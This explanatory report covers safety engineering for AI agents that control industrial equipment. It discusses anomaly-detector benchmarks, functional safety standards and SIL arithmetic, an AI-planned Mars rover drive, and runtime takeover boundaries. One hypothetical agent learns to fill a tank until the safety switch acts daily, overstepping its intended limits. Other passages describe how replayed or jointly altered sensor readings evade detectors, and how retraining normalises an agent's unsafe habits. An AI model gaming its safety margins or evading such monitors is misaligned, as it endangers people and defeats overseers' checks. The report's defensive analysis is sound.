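| Small setpoint changes that look like an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Growing noise and lost precision | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Artificial oscillation in the flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
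| Earlier readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the real plant, the best of the classical detectors, which include PCA, flagged every altered reading for seven of the nine alterations tried. The best neural detector never flagged more than 12 percent of the altered readings. Every detector missed replays of earlier readings, the method Stuxnet used.

The comparison somewhat favours the classical detectors, because Blakely picked the best of four classical detectors but the best of only two neural ones. He also tested on periods that had appeared, unaltered, in the detectors' training data. The plant was in steady operation for 96.4 percent of the segments in its record, which included no startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects that neural networks could perform better on a plant that often changes how it operates, but this record can't be used to determine whether they would.

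A detector with a good average score can still miss one type of fault entirely. One of Blakely's classical detectors measures how fast readings change. A constant offset doesn't affect those changes, so the detector did no better than chance at finding one. It also rated a frozen sensor as healthier than a working one, because a frozen reading has no noise. PCA, which compares levels, found the frozen sensors easily. A site that uses two detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things.

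A detector's results on a simulator are a poor predictor of how often it will catch faults at a real plant. In Blakely's tests, detectors that did relatively well on the simulator also tended to do relatively well at the plant, but their detection rates differed between the two. He cites Hartung and colleagues, who tested thirty methods and found much lower scores on real pilot plants than those commonly published for the same chemical simulator.

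Detectors trained on examples of attacks can miss new kinds of attack. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wagner and colleagues (2022) found that detection rates for some attack types fell to between 3.2 and 14.7 percent when those types were left out of the training data.

The spacecraft results are similarly mixed. On the full set of Mission 2 channels, the best method Kotowski and colleagues tried was a simple rule based on how many standard deviations a reading is from the average. Using more channels also created more chances for false alarms, and *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) again reports notable changes in performance between using a few channels and using all of them. A newer method, in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026), kept false alarms low on Mission 1, with a precision of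 0.852, but caught only 41 percent of events. On Mission 2 it caught 62 percent, with a precision of 0.721.

### When readings are missing or noisy

Most test sets have few missing readings, so these results come from much more complete data than sparse telemetry provides. Few researchers have measured how much a detector's performance drops when readings are missing, and the two most detailed recent experiments use server and spacecraft data instead of plant data.

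In *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) set 10, 25 or 50 percent of channels to zero and measured the effect on ten detectors. They used a score on which guessing gets roughly 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Averaged over the data sets and the three levels of channel loss, the best detector fell from 0.673 to 0.643, and the runner-up, an autoencoder, fell from 0.624 to 0.585. Added noise lowered their scores by 0.032 and 0.017, respectively. Because the autoencoder started close to 0.5, losing channels removed about a third of its margin over guessing. The weakest detector's score did not fall, because it was barely better than guessing to begin with.

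Wei and colleagues also shifted the readings by up to ten time steps, which hardly affected any score. But they shifted the whole test record together, so the result is little evidence of how detectors would perform in a plant where one sensor's readings arrive later than another's.

In *Don't Just Impute, Detect*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed continuous blocks of readings, which is closer to how radio links fail. Many systems fill such gaps with estimates before looking for anomalies. Park and colleagues explain that this is risky because a program trained on normal data fills the gap with the most likely normal readings, which can erase the anomaly. Filling the gap can also leave unnatural joins at its edges, which set off false alarms.

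With 40 percent of the readings removed from one server's record, a plain detector caught 34 percent of the anomalous points that were missing from a quarter to a half of the windows it examined, and 21 percent of those missing from more than half. A gap-filler that Park and colleagues trained to preserve signs of anomalies raised these figures to 78 and 83 percent, although the second group had only 51 points. The false-alarm rate rose from 2.7 to 3.7 percent, which is about 53 false alarms a day at one reading a minute.

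The benefit depended on having other sensors to fill the gap from. F1 rose by 0.356 with all 38 channels but by only 0.041 with one. With fewer than six channels, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. On the two NASA spacecraft datasets, which each have only one continuous sensor channel, the method made detection slightly worse. It would therefore help least at a site like the remote tank, which has only one gauge.

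The experiment was also easier for the detector than a real outage would be. The detector processes overlapping stretches of the record, and Park and colleagues removed different readings from each stretch, so every anomalous point still appeared in some of them. When a radio fails, the readings it would have sent are missing from every stretch.

*Finding Time Series Anomalies using Granular-ball Vector Data Description* (2025) reports that every detector it tested got much worse when the data had both drift and noise. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) studies programs that estimate an unmeasured quantity from other sensors. Training such a program with channels randomly removed made it almost unaffected by the loss of one, provided something else had already identified the failed sensor. *CRAFTIIF* (2026) gives less weight to stretches with some missing data and gives no verdict when too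 much is missing, which is equivalent to answering "unknown".

Neither Wei and colleagues nor Park and colleagues measured how much missing readings delay the alarm. A plant could measure this by replaying its own records with readings removed.

### 16,000 false alarms for each true one

A detector that scores well on SWaT can still be useless at the tank, because real hazards are much rarer than attacks on a testbed. Suppose the detector checks one reading a minute, or 1,440 a day, and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal readings. It then raises 14.4 false alarms a day, or 14,400 in 1,000 days. If a hazard occurs once every 1,000 days and the detector has a 90 percent chance of catching it, the detector raises an average of 14,400 ÷ 0.9 = 16,000 false alarms for each true one.

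The ratio of false to true alarms is better if we count flagged readings instead of hazards, but it is still poor. If the hazard lasts 20 minutes and the detector flags 18 of the 20 readings, there are 800 false flags for each true one. The same detector would have a precision of about 92 percent on SWaT, where 12 percent of readings are anomalous.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to Blakely's 0.1 percent still leaves 1,600 false alarms for each true one. True and false alarms would be equally common only if the detector wrongly flagged one normal reading in 1.6 million. At one reading per minute, that is one false alarm in about three years, so a test set with a few days of normal data is too short to confirm a rate that low.

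### What fewer false alarms cost

A persistence rule waits for several flagged readings in a row before it raises an alarm. If false flags occurred independently, requiring three in a row would reduce false alarms at the tank from 14,400 in 1,000 days to about 1.4. The rule also delays real alarms by at least two minutes, during which the water can rise 6 cm. If readings came every five minutes, that delay would be ten minutes, half the time the water takes to rise from the alarm level to the rim.

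Missing readings delay an alarm that requires three flags in a row. Suppose the detector flags 90 percent of the readings during a hazard, and a missing reading resets the count. With one reading a minute and none missing, the alarm takes 3.7 minutes on average. If the radio loses half the readings at random, it takes 18 minutes. If the software skips the gaps and counts only the readings it receives, the average falls to about 7 minutes. The way the software handles missing readings can therefore determine whether the warning comes in time.

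In practice, false flags also tend to come in runs, because whatever caused the first one is often still present a minute later. If each false flag has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, the 14.4 false flags a day form about 2.9 runs, of which about 1.8 last at least three readings. The persistence rule then removes only about a third of the interruptions.

Grouping alarms is more useful. If the software combines each run of alarms into one, the supervisor gets 2.9 alarms a day instead of 14.4, and the first warning comes just as early. But if the groups cover too long a period or too many sensors, a second fault can start within an existing group and go unnoticed.

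Raising the standard for an alarm has a more direct drawback, which is that the method can miss more real events. On six channels of ESA's Mission 1, discarding the weaker detections raised one method's precision from 0.148 to 0.999, which almost eliminated false alarms. It also cut recall from 0.894 to 0.424, so the method caught about four events in ten instead of about nine.

Information about what the plant is doing can remove some false alarms. *M²AD* (2025) describes a detector used at two industrial sites. When the developers also gave it each machine's throughput and availability, false alarms fell by 16.5 percent at one site and 12 percent at the other. On average, it flagged one anomaly per machine every two months. The developers considered this low rate crucial for winning the technicians' trust. However, the detector missed many breakdowns at one site.

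Engineers can also check readings against the plant's design, for example by comparing a tank's level with its flows. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) found that such hand-written checks worked well against attacks on SWaT that disturbed the physical process, but could miss replayed readings. Writing the checks by hand was practical because SWaT has only 42 sensors and actuators, whereas a commercial plant may have hundreds. Noise can delay detection by hiding a small mismatch between level and flow for several minutes. An attacker can also alter related sensors together so that their readings still agree. When Blakely did this, detectors that look for broken relations between sensors flagged every altered reading on the simulator but only 2 percent on the real plant.

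### When an AI agent changes what is normal

An anomaly detector detects whether readings are unusual, not whether they are dangerous. This difference matters more when an AI agent runs the equipment, because the agent may operate it in ways that don't appear in the detector's training data.

Suppose operators have always kept the tank's level between 2 and 3 metres, and a new agent learns to let it fall to 1.5 metres in the evening and refill the tank overnight, when electricity is cheap. This is safe if 1.5 metres is enough for the customers, but a detector trained on the operators' record will raise an alarm every evening. Such false alarms could be common. In the data from ESA's Mission 2, rare normal events outnumber real anomalies by almost 20 to 1, and none of the methods that Kotowski and colleagues tested could explicitly distinguish the two. Giving the detector the agent's commands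 would help, as it would with spacecraft resets, but an unusual reading can be unsafe even when a command explains it.

Anomaly detectors can also miss dangerous conditions that resemble normal operation. A detector trained on earlier startups at Texas City could well have classified both the high filling and the falling level reading as normal. Similarly, if an agent fills the tank on schedule while the gauge reads 20 cm low, a detector that receives only the gauge readings and pump commands will not flag a problem.

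If an agent updates itself every night, as the hotel's valve agent is designed to do, the detector might need frequent retraining so that it doesn't flag harmless new habits. But retraining on the agent's own record makes the detector treat whatever the agent has been doing as normal. If the agent has spent a month filling the tank to 10 cm below the rim without an overflow, the retrained detector will no longer flag it.

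## What do functional safety standards demand for faults that go unseen?

An anomaly detector can't flag a fault that doesn't show in the readings, such as a dead high-level switch at the remote water tank. Functional safety standards, which cover protective equipment like this switch, assume that some faults will stay hidden. They require designers to estimate how often such faults occur, how long they last and whether the protection will still work often enough.

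The general functional safety standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants, such as refineries and chemical works.

### From a hazard to a target

Designers start with a hazard and estimate how often it would cause harm without protection. Suppose a tank would flood an occupied building if it overflowed, and the AI agent or its gauge would let it overfill once every five years. If the company will accept one overflow in 500 years, the protection may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed.

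The designer then assigns a safety function, an action that brings the machine to a safe state or keeps it there. A safe state is one in which the machine can be left without unacceptable risk. At the tank, the safety function is to cut the pump's power when the water reaches the high-level switch.

The safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, sets the range of reliability that a safety function must meet. For protection needed no more than about once a year, the standards use the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), the chance that the protection will not work when needed. For protection needed more often, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

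| SIL | PFDavg, for rare use | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank's limit of 0.01 is the upper edge of SIL 2. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, provides a framework and example methods for choosing a SIL but does not specify which one a given hazard needs. The draft rules out claims better than the top of SIL 4 for any single system, on the grounds that complex equipment can't currently achieve more.

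### How long a fault stays hidden

Some failures of the switch are safe, because they stop the pump when there is no need. Dangerous failures leave the pump running when the water is too high. Automatic self-tests detect some of these, at a rate engineers write as λDD, and miss the rest, at a rate of λDU. Diagnostic coverage is the share that the self-tests detect:

diagnostic coverage = λDD ÷ (λDD + λDU)

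A failure that the self-tests miss lasts until someone carries out a proof test, a periodic check meant to reveal hidden faults. At the tank, this could mean raising the water to the switch and seeing whether the pump stops. Suppose the proof tests are T hours apart and find every fault. The chance that the switch has a hidden fault is then zero just after a test and rises almost steadily to about λDU·T just before the next one. The average is half of that:

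PFDavg ≈ λDU·T/2

Suppose the switch has 2×10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or one every six years or so, and the operator tests it once a year (8,760 hours). With 90 percent diagnostic coverage, λDU is 2×10⁻⁶ an hour and PFDavg is about 0.009, in the SIL 2 range. If coverage falls to 60 percent, λDU rises to 8×10⁻⁶ and PFDavg to about 0.035, which is only in the SIL 1 range.

The formula leaves out detected failures, which is reasonable if the self-test stops the pump when it finds a fault. But if the self-test only reports the fault by radio, the pump runs without a working switch until someone repairs the switch. This adds λDD multiplied by the repair time to the formula's result. With 90 percent coverage and two weeks for the report to arrive and a technician to reach the site, this adds 0.006 and pushes the switch out of the SIL 2 range. A poor radio link can therefore make the protection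 less reliable, even though the switch doesn't need the link to stop the pump.

The formula also assumes a perfect proof test, and the rod test at Texas City was imperfect. If the yearly test at the tank misses 20 percent of hidden faults, these remain until someone replaces the switch. Over a ten-year life, they contribute 0.2 × 2×10⁻⁶ × 87,600 ÷ 2, or about 0.018, twice the original estimate for the whole switch.

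The table applies these calculations to the tank, still assuming that it overfills once every five years.

| Switch and tests | PFDavg | SIL range | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% coverage, yearly test | 0.009 | 2 | 570 years |
| 60% coverage, yearly test | 0.035 | 1 | 140 years |
| 60% coverage, test every three months | 0.009 | 2 | 570 years |
| 90% coverage, yearly test, two weeks to repair detected faults | 0.015 | 1 | 340 years |
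| 90% coverage, yearly test that misses 20% of hidden faults | 0.025 | 1 | 200 years |

More frequent proof tests can make up for weak self-tests, but each one may require a trip to a remote site. The SIL applies to the whole safety function, including the relay that cuts the power, and even the best switch in the table uses almost all of the allowed PFDavg. If the relay and its wiring had a PFDavg of 0.003, the total would be 0.012, and the function would miss its target. IEC 61508 also sets requirements for redundancy and design quality, so a low PFDavg alone isn't enough to meet a SIL.

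Diagnostic coverage depends on how common each dangerous fault is, so it can differ from a detector's score on a test set. Suppose 80 percent of dangerous gauge failures are stuck readings and 20 percent are slow drifts. A detector that catches every drift but no stuck readings detects one of the two fault types, but its diagnostic coverage is only 20 percent. Blakely's detectors flagged every altered reading for some kinds of alteration and none for others. Converting those results into a diagnostic coverage figure would require knowing how common each fault is at a plant.

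All these figures describe random hardware failures, such as a corroded contact. The disabled switch at Buncefield was a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and will recur until someone changes the design, the procedure or the maintenance. The installer misunderstood what the padlock was for, and no failure rate from a data sheet would have included that. The IEC concedes in its draft that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard instead sets rules for how people specify, design, test and maintain the equipment, and a company that has met all the rules may treat the numerical target as achieved. A SIL claim therefore depends on evidence that people followed a sound process as well as on arithmetic.

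### How quickly the protection must act

Protection that works can still act too late to prevent harm. The process safety time is the time between a dangerous failure and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. If the pump fails to stop when the water reaches the alarm level, the process safety time is the 20 minutes the tank takes to overflow at full inflow. Detecting the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the pump must all happen within that time.

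Suppose the tank's protection is an alarm in the control room, and an operator there stops the pump by radio. The designer could divide up the 20 minutes like this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Operator notices the alarm, works out the cause and acts | 10 minutes |
| Radio delay, in both directions | 2 minutes |
| Pump stops | 1 minute |
| Left for detecting high water | 7 minutes |

To avoid false alarms, the software waits for two high readings. In the worst case, the water passes the alarm level just after a reading, so the second high reading comes two full intervals later. Those two intervals must fit into seven minutes, which means readings at most 3.5 minutes apart. If the radio may lose one reading, three intervals must fit, and the limit falls to 2 minutes 20 seconds. In general:

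longest interval = time left for detection ÷ (high readings needed + readings that may be lost)

At one reading every five minutes, as in the hotel cooling system, this alarm would be too slow even on a perfect link. Gauge error also uses up some of the seven minutes. If the gauge reads 20 cm low, the water is already 20 cm above the alarm level before a high reading is possible, and 6 minutes 40 seconds have passed. Two readings would have to arrive in the remaining 20 seconds. A requirement for how often to measure is therefore incomplete without a requirement for how accurate the measurements are.

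The ten minutes allowed for the operator are also an assumption, and they are reasonable only if the operator is already at the screen and can act from there. If the stop command fails and someone has to drive to the site, the alarm can't prevent the overflow, no matter how often the gauge reports.

A float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply avoids most of these delays because it needs no operator, radio or series of readings. Once it cuts the power, the pump may take a minute to stop, and the water rises by up to 3 cm. A switch 10 cm below the rim would leave over two minutes to spare. The link no longer affects whether the pump stops in time, and the alarm at 60 cm becomes an early warning that lets the operator fix the problem before the switch acts.

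ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar measure called the fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The mechanism has to detect the fault and respond within that interval. For a steering fault at motorway speed, the interval can be well under a second, so a remote supervisor can't be part of the response. Designers have to put the protection in the vehicle, and they have far less choice about this than they do at the tank.

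### Separating the protection from the agent

Adding a second switch helps less when a single cause can disable both. Suppose the tank has two identical switches with 60 percent coverage, either of which can stop the pump, and the operator tests both once a year. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed just before a test is (λDU·T)², and the average over the year is a third of that, or 0.0016. But a common cause, such as ice or a wrongly set test lever, can disable both. If one dangerous failure in ten has such a cause, it adds 0.1 × 0.035 = 0.0035. Common causes then account for roughly two thirds of the total, which is about 0.005.

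Engineers reduce this share by using different types of instrument, separate power supplies and different maintenance crews. By contrast, Buncefield's three high-level alarms all relied on one gauge.

Sharing a sensor between the agent and the protection is worse still. Suppose half of the tank's overfillings happen because the gauge reads low. If the protection uses that gauge too, it will miss them all. The tank then overflows at least once every ten years, even if the rest of the protection never fails. IEC 61511 therefore requires separation between a plant's control system and its safety system. Designers may share equipment only if they can show that sharing it doesn't compromise the safety function.

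The standards also limit how much risk reduction a company can claim for an ordinary control system, meaning one not built to functional safety standards. Under IEC 61511, the limit is a factor of 10. A control-room program that monitors the gauge and stops the pump may work 99 times in 100, but a designer can claim only nine in ten. The designer also can't assume that the control system will cause a dangerous situation less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The estimate of one overfilling in five years is within this limit. A vendor's claim that its agent would overfill the tank only once in 1,000 years is not, unless the vendor developed the agent to a functional safety standard.

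The cap gives a well-made monitor too little credit, but it prevents a common mistake. A designer might leave out the float switch because a learned detector scored 99 percent on last year's records, even though the detector may do much worse in new conditions.

### What the standards say about AI

The most detailed international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it.

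TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. The first is by usage level, which depends on how the AI relates to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Learned model decides when to cut the pump's power |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions automatically | Learned model checks the float switch for faults |
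| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | AI writes the code for the cut-off |
| B2 | Used only to develop a function that can't make decisions automatically | AI writes the code for a display of test results |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Agent runs the pump and changes how often the cut-off has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect on it | AI writes monthly reports on water use |

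The second classification is by technology class, which depends on how well engineers can check the AI. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review using existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods exist. A large neural network is more likely to be in Class II or III, even if the software library that runs it is in Class I.

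At level D, the existing standards apply to every technology class, and the AI may keep learning while it operates. At every other level, the AI must finish learning before it goes into use, because an AI that keeps changing moves away from the behaviour that people tested. The hotel's valve agent would retrain every night, so its design would be acceptable only at level D. According to the 2024 report, no suitable methods were known for Class III at the other levels.

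Keeping an agent at level D is harder than it looks. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and almost any agent that controls a machine does this. An agent trained to store as much cheap water as possible might learn to fill the tank until the float switch stops the pump, because it was never penalized for this in training. The switch would then act every day instead of once every five years, and any hidden failure would cause an overflow at the next filling. With the same switch, the average time between overflows would fall from 570 years to 57, even if the self-test stopped the pump for every failure it detected.

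A designer can deal with this by assuming the worst the agent could do. If the agent relied on the switch every day, limiting overflows to one in 500 years would require a hidden dangerous failure rate of no more than about 2.3×10⁻⁷ an hour, roughly a ninth of this switch's rate. Alternatively, a fixed limit on the agent's commands could stop normal filling before the level reaches the switch, and the operator could count how often the switch acts.

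*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the levels to a system for ships taking on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown, independent of the AI, closes the valves when the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn. Because this shutdown works even if the AI's input checks and monitoring fail, Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at level D.

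That classification is open to question. The forecasts are meant to let operators avoid an emergency shutdown, so they change how often the shutdown is needed, which matches the report's example of level C. The AI and the shutdown can also use the same hydrogen sensors. If those sensors read too low, operators could see a reassuring forecast while the shutdown failed to trigger. The design is still much safer than one that relies on the AI to close the valves, but the shutdown needs at least some sensors of its own to be fully independent. Flehmig and colleagues tested the AI on leak experiments in an open-ended channel, not on a ship.

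Binding requirements for AI in safety functions are still being developed. According to the British standards body BSI, existing general standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI harder for industries to adopt. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is intended to address this, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for the first part, the document is for use alongside existing functional safety standards and covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. ISO (2026) registered all three parts as committee drafts in February 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

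Voting on the final text of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published standard. IEC's summary of the new hardware part lists added requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures, both of which matter when telemetry is sparse.

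The 2025 IEC draft applies the standard unchanged to Class I AI software, and to Class II only together with TS 22440. It doesn't apply the standard to Class III software, although SILs can apply to the hardware that runs it. If the new edition keeps this wording and is published before TS 22440, its Class II rules will depend on an unfinished specification.

### Hazards without a fault

Functional safety standards were written to address malfunctions, but a machine can also be dangerous when everything works as designed. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes how the road vehicle standards divide the problem.

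According to that 2025 case study, ISO 26262 covers random and systematic faults, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where a working system isn't good enough for its situation, such as a camera dazzled by a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI and works together with the other two.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but the problem it addresses, hazards that arise without any component failing, is common in industry. The displacer at Texas City gave a false level mainly because the liquid had risen above the span it could measure, and a self-test for broken parts might have found nothing wrong. Similarly, an AI agent could mismanage a sudden thaw because its training data contained none, even with every sensor, computer and pump working correctly. Diagnostic coverage does not measure how well a design handles such cases because it concerns only failures.

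### Does failure arithmetic fit a learned agent?

Critics of applying SILs to AI object that a learned model doesn't fail the way a switch does. Switches wear out at different times, so a failure rate describes a large number of them well. A trained network that responds badly to a certain set of readings will do so whenever they occur, and so will every copy of it. How often it fails depends on how often those readings occur, which can change with the weather, the customers or the agent's own behaviour.

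Long testing doesn't fully answer the objection. If an agent runs for n hours without a dangerous error, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n an hour, assuming errors occur at random and conditions stay the same. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour would therefore take 300,000 error-free hours, or 34 years at one tank. Running 34 tanks for a year gives the same number of hours but much weaker evidence, because a regional drought or thaw would affect all of them at once. If the agent retrains every night, the count would, strictly speaking, have to restart after each retraining.

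Bugs in ordinary software are also systematic failures, and the standards address them through rules about specification, review and testing. But those rules depend on someone having written down what the software should do for each input, and a learned model gets much of its behaviour from data. Following the rules therefore provides less assurance about a learned model than about a hand-written program.

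The usual approach is to keep the AI agent outside the safety function and give that function to a simpler device, such as a float switch that shuts off a tank's pump. Engineers then need failure rates only for the switch, which suits such calculations. For the agent, they need only a cautious upper limit on how often it can create a dangerous situation. This works well for the tank because a cheap instrument can detect the danger and switching off the pump is safe.

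A float switch protects only against overflow. Other safety functions would be needed to stop an agent from running the tank dry or burning out the pump with constant restarts, and someone would have to think of those hazards first. Some machines have dangers that no simple instrument can recognise. A driverless car needs something like a learned model to tell a pedestrian from a shadow, so the safety function itself includes AI. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes using a runtime monitor as the independent safety mechanism that ISO 26262 requires for such a component. But the standard also requires sufficient diagnostic coverage, and calculating that takes a list of the AI's dangerous failures and how often each occurs, which developers rarely have.

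## How can the AI agent's own decisions be checked?

A float switch can stop the pump at the remote water tank whatever the AI agent does, but it will be needed less often if the agent issues fewer dangerous commands. The agent's commands are easier to check than most things at the site because they are digital. Software can copy each one exactly and inspect it before it reaches the equipment, even if the only data about the water comes from a single gauge on a weak radio link.

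### What a command log can show

A complete log takes up little storage. One command a minute, at 200 bytes an entry, comes to about 105 megabytes a year. The site can store entries while the radio is down and send them later, but nobody can later measure a level that no sensor recorded.

A list of the agent's commands isn't enough to explain an overflow. If each log entry also includes the reading the agent used and the time the gauge took it, an investigator can tell whether the agent chose badly on the data it had and whether that data was late. The log can't show that the gauge read low, because it contains only the gauge's own figure. The log also needs to be stored where the agent can't edit it and a controller reset can't erase it. Resets erased the log at the Polish heating plant.

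Even a perfect log records only the agent's commands, just as the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position. Confirmation that the controller accepted a command doesn't show that the actuator moved or that the process responded.

NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars can move much less than it is commanded to. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes sandy slopes of about 20° where the wheels slipped by more than 94 percent, so a valid command to drive 10 metres would move the rover less than 60 cm. The rover measures its actual movement by visual odometry, which tracks ground features from one photograph to the next. This has worked 99.83 percent of the time, but one 75-metre stretch was so featureless that it caused 34 failures, 42 percent of the mission's total up to December 2025.

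Those failures halted two drives. For the third, the planners switched off the usual protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because the rover is designed to be able to free itself after turning its wheels that far without moving forward. The ground there was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to sink. This is a sensible way to set a measurement interval because it is based on how long the machine can go unobserved without lasting harm.

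### An AI-planned drive on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Mars rover Perseverance followed routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth can steer it. On 10 December it drove for two and a half hours at an average of about 98 metres an hour. Even with a continuous link, it would have covered about 65 metres in the 40 minutes needed for a picture to reach Earth and a stop command to return. Mistakes can be permanent, as when an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

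Human planners at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) normally set the rover's waypoints, the fixed points where it starts on new instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these two drives, Claude set them. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude analysed high-resolution orbital images and slope data, identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* adds that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language made for Mars rovers.

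The engineers ran the plan's commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. They did this to check whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software and to predict where the rover would end up and what hazards it might meet. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, photographs taken from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, so the engineers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

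Claude had not seen those photographs, yet JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. That seems to be true only of the orbital data. JPL also says the route was made without input from human route planners, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the changes.

Between waypoints, the rover's own navigation software, AutoNav, steered the rover. In its standard mode, AutoNav builds a map of the ground from stereo images and steers around obstacles and keep-out zones that planners have marked. The rover has covered about 75 percent of its total distance in this mode. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths that AutoNav evaluated from moment to moment on 10 December, which lets planners see why it selected one over another. This kind of record is possible because AutoNav compares explicit alternatives, but it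 doesn't explain why Claude put a waypoint where it did.

The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, but two successful drives are weak evidence of how often Claude's plans would fail. A planner whose routes failed half the time would still have a one in four chance of succeeding twice in a row. AutoNav could also have compensated for a mediocre route. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve planning time, and they could use some of the time saved for more checking.

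A simulation's accuracy also depends on its assumptions about the ground. While Perseverance was climbing out of Jezero Crater, human planners judged one slope to be easy because it was only moderately steep and looked harmless. The soil gave the wheels very little grip, and many drives stopped early. A simulation that assumed firm soil based on the same images would also have predicted that those drives would finish, however many variables it tracked.

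The tank has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent proposes to run the pump for 40 minutes, the gauge reads 2 metres and the permitted maximum is 3.3 metres. The simulation predicts a rise of 1.2 metres, to 3.2 metres, so the plan passes the check. But if the gauge reads 20 cm low, the water will reach 3.4 metres.

### Taking control at a boundary

Engineers can review a whole plan when they have hours to do it, but if an agent issues a new command every few seconds, each command needs an automatic check.

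In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a trusted controller takes over from a complex one, such as a learned agent, when the machine reaches a computed boundary. Inside that boundary, the trusted controller can keep the machine safe even in the worst case, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the agent.

At the tank, the trusted controller just stops the pump. The water can rise 3 cm before the pump comes to rest, so with perfect and continuous knowledge of the level the boundary could be 3 cm below the rim. Imperfect telemetry moves it inward:

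boundary distance = fastest rise × (stopping time + time between usable readings + radio delay) + gauge error

The table applies this to a takeover decision made in the control room, with readings every five minutes.

| Allowance | Adds | Boundary below the rim |
|---|---|---|
| Pump takes 1 minute to stop | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Readings are 5 minutes apart | 15 cm | 18 cm |
| Radio takes 2 minutes in total, both ways | 6 cm | 24 cm |
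| One reading may be lost | 15 cm | 39 cm |
| Gauge may read 20 cm low | 20 cm | 59 cm |

The agent has to leave the top 59 cm of the tank, or 59 cubic metres of storage, unused, almost entirely because the telemetry is poor. With a float switch wired to the pump and accurate to 1 cm, it would have to leave only 4 cm unused. An operator can use this calculation to decide whether a better sensor is worth buying.

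Errors in speed matter more on a moving vehicle because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 10 metres a second, a vehicle that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If its true speed could be 11 metres a second, it needs 12.1. A possible position error adds 1 metre, and a reading half a second old adds another 5.5, assuming that the vehicle hasn't accelerated since the reading. The total is then 18.6 metres.

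The Perseverance rover has had this problem. Its position estimate gets worse as it drives, and the error can reach 35 metres on a long drive, according to JPL's *Mars Global Localization Pinpoints Perseverance’s Location*. The rover may then stop early because it could be too close to a hazard. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) notes that the growing uncertainty can also block a narrow passage. For example, a 60-metre gap between two keep-out zones effectively closes once the rover's position could be wrong by 30 metres in either direction.

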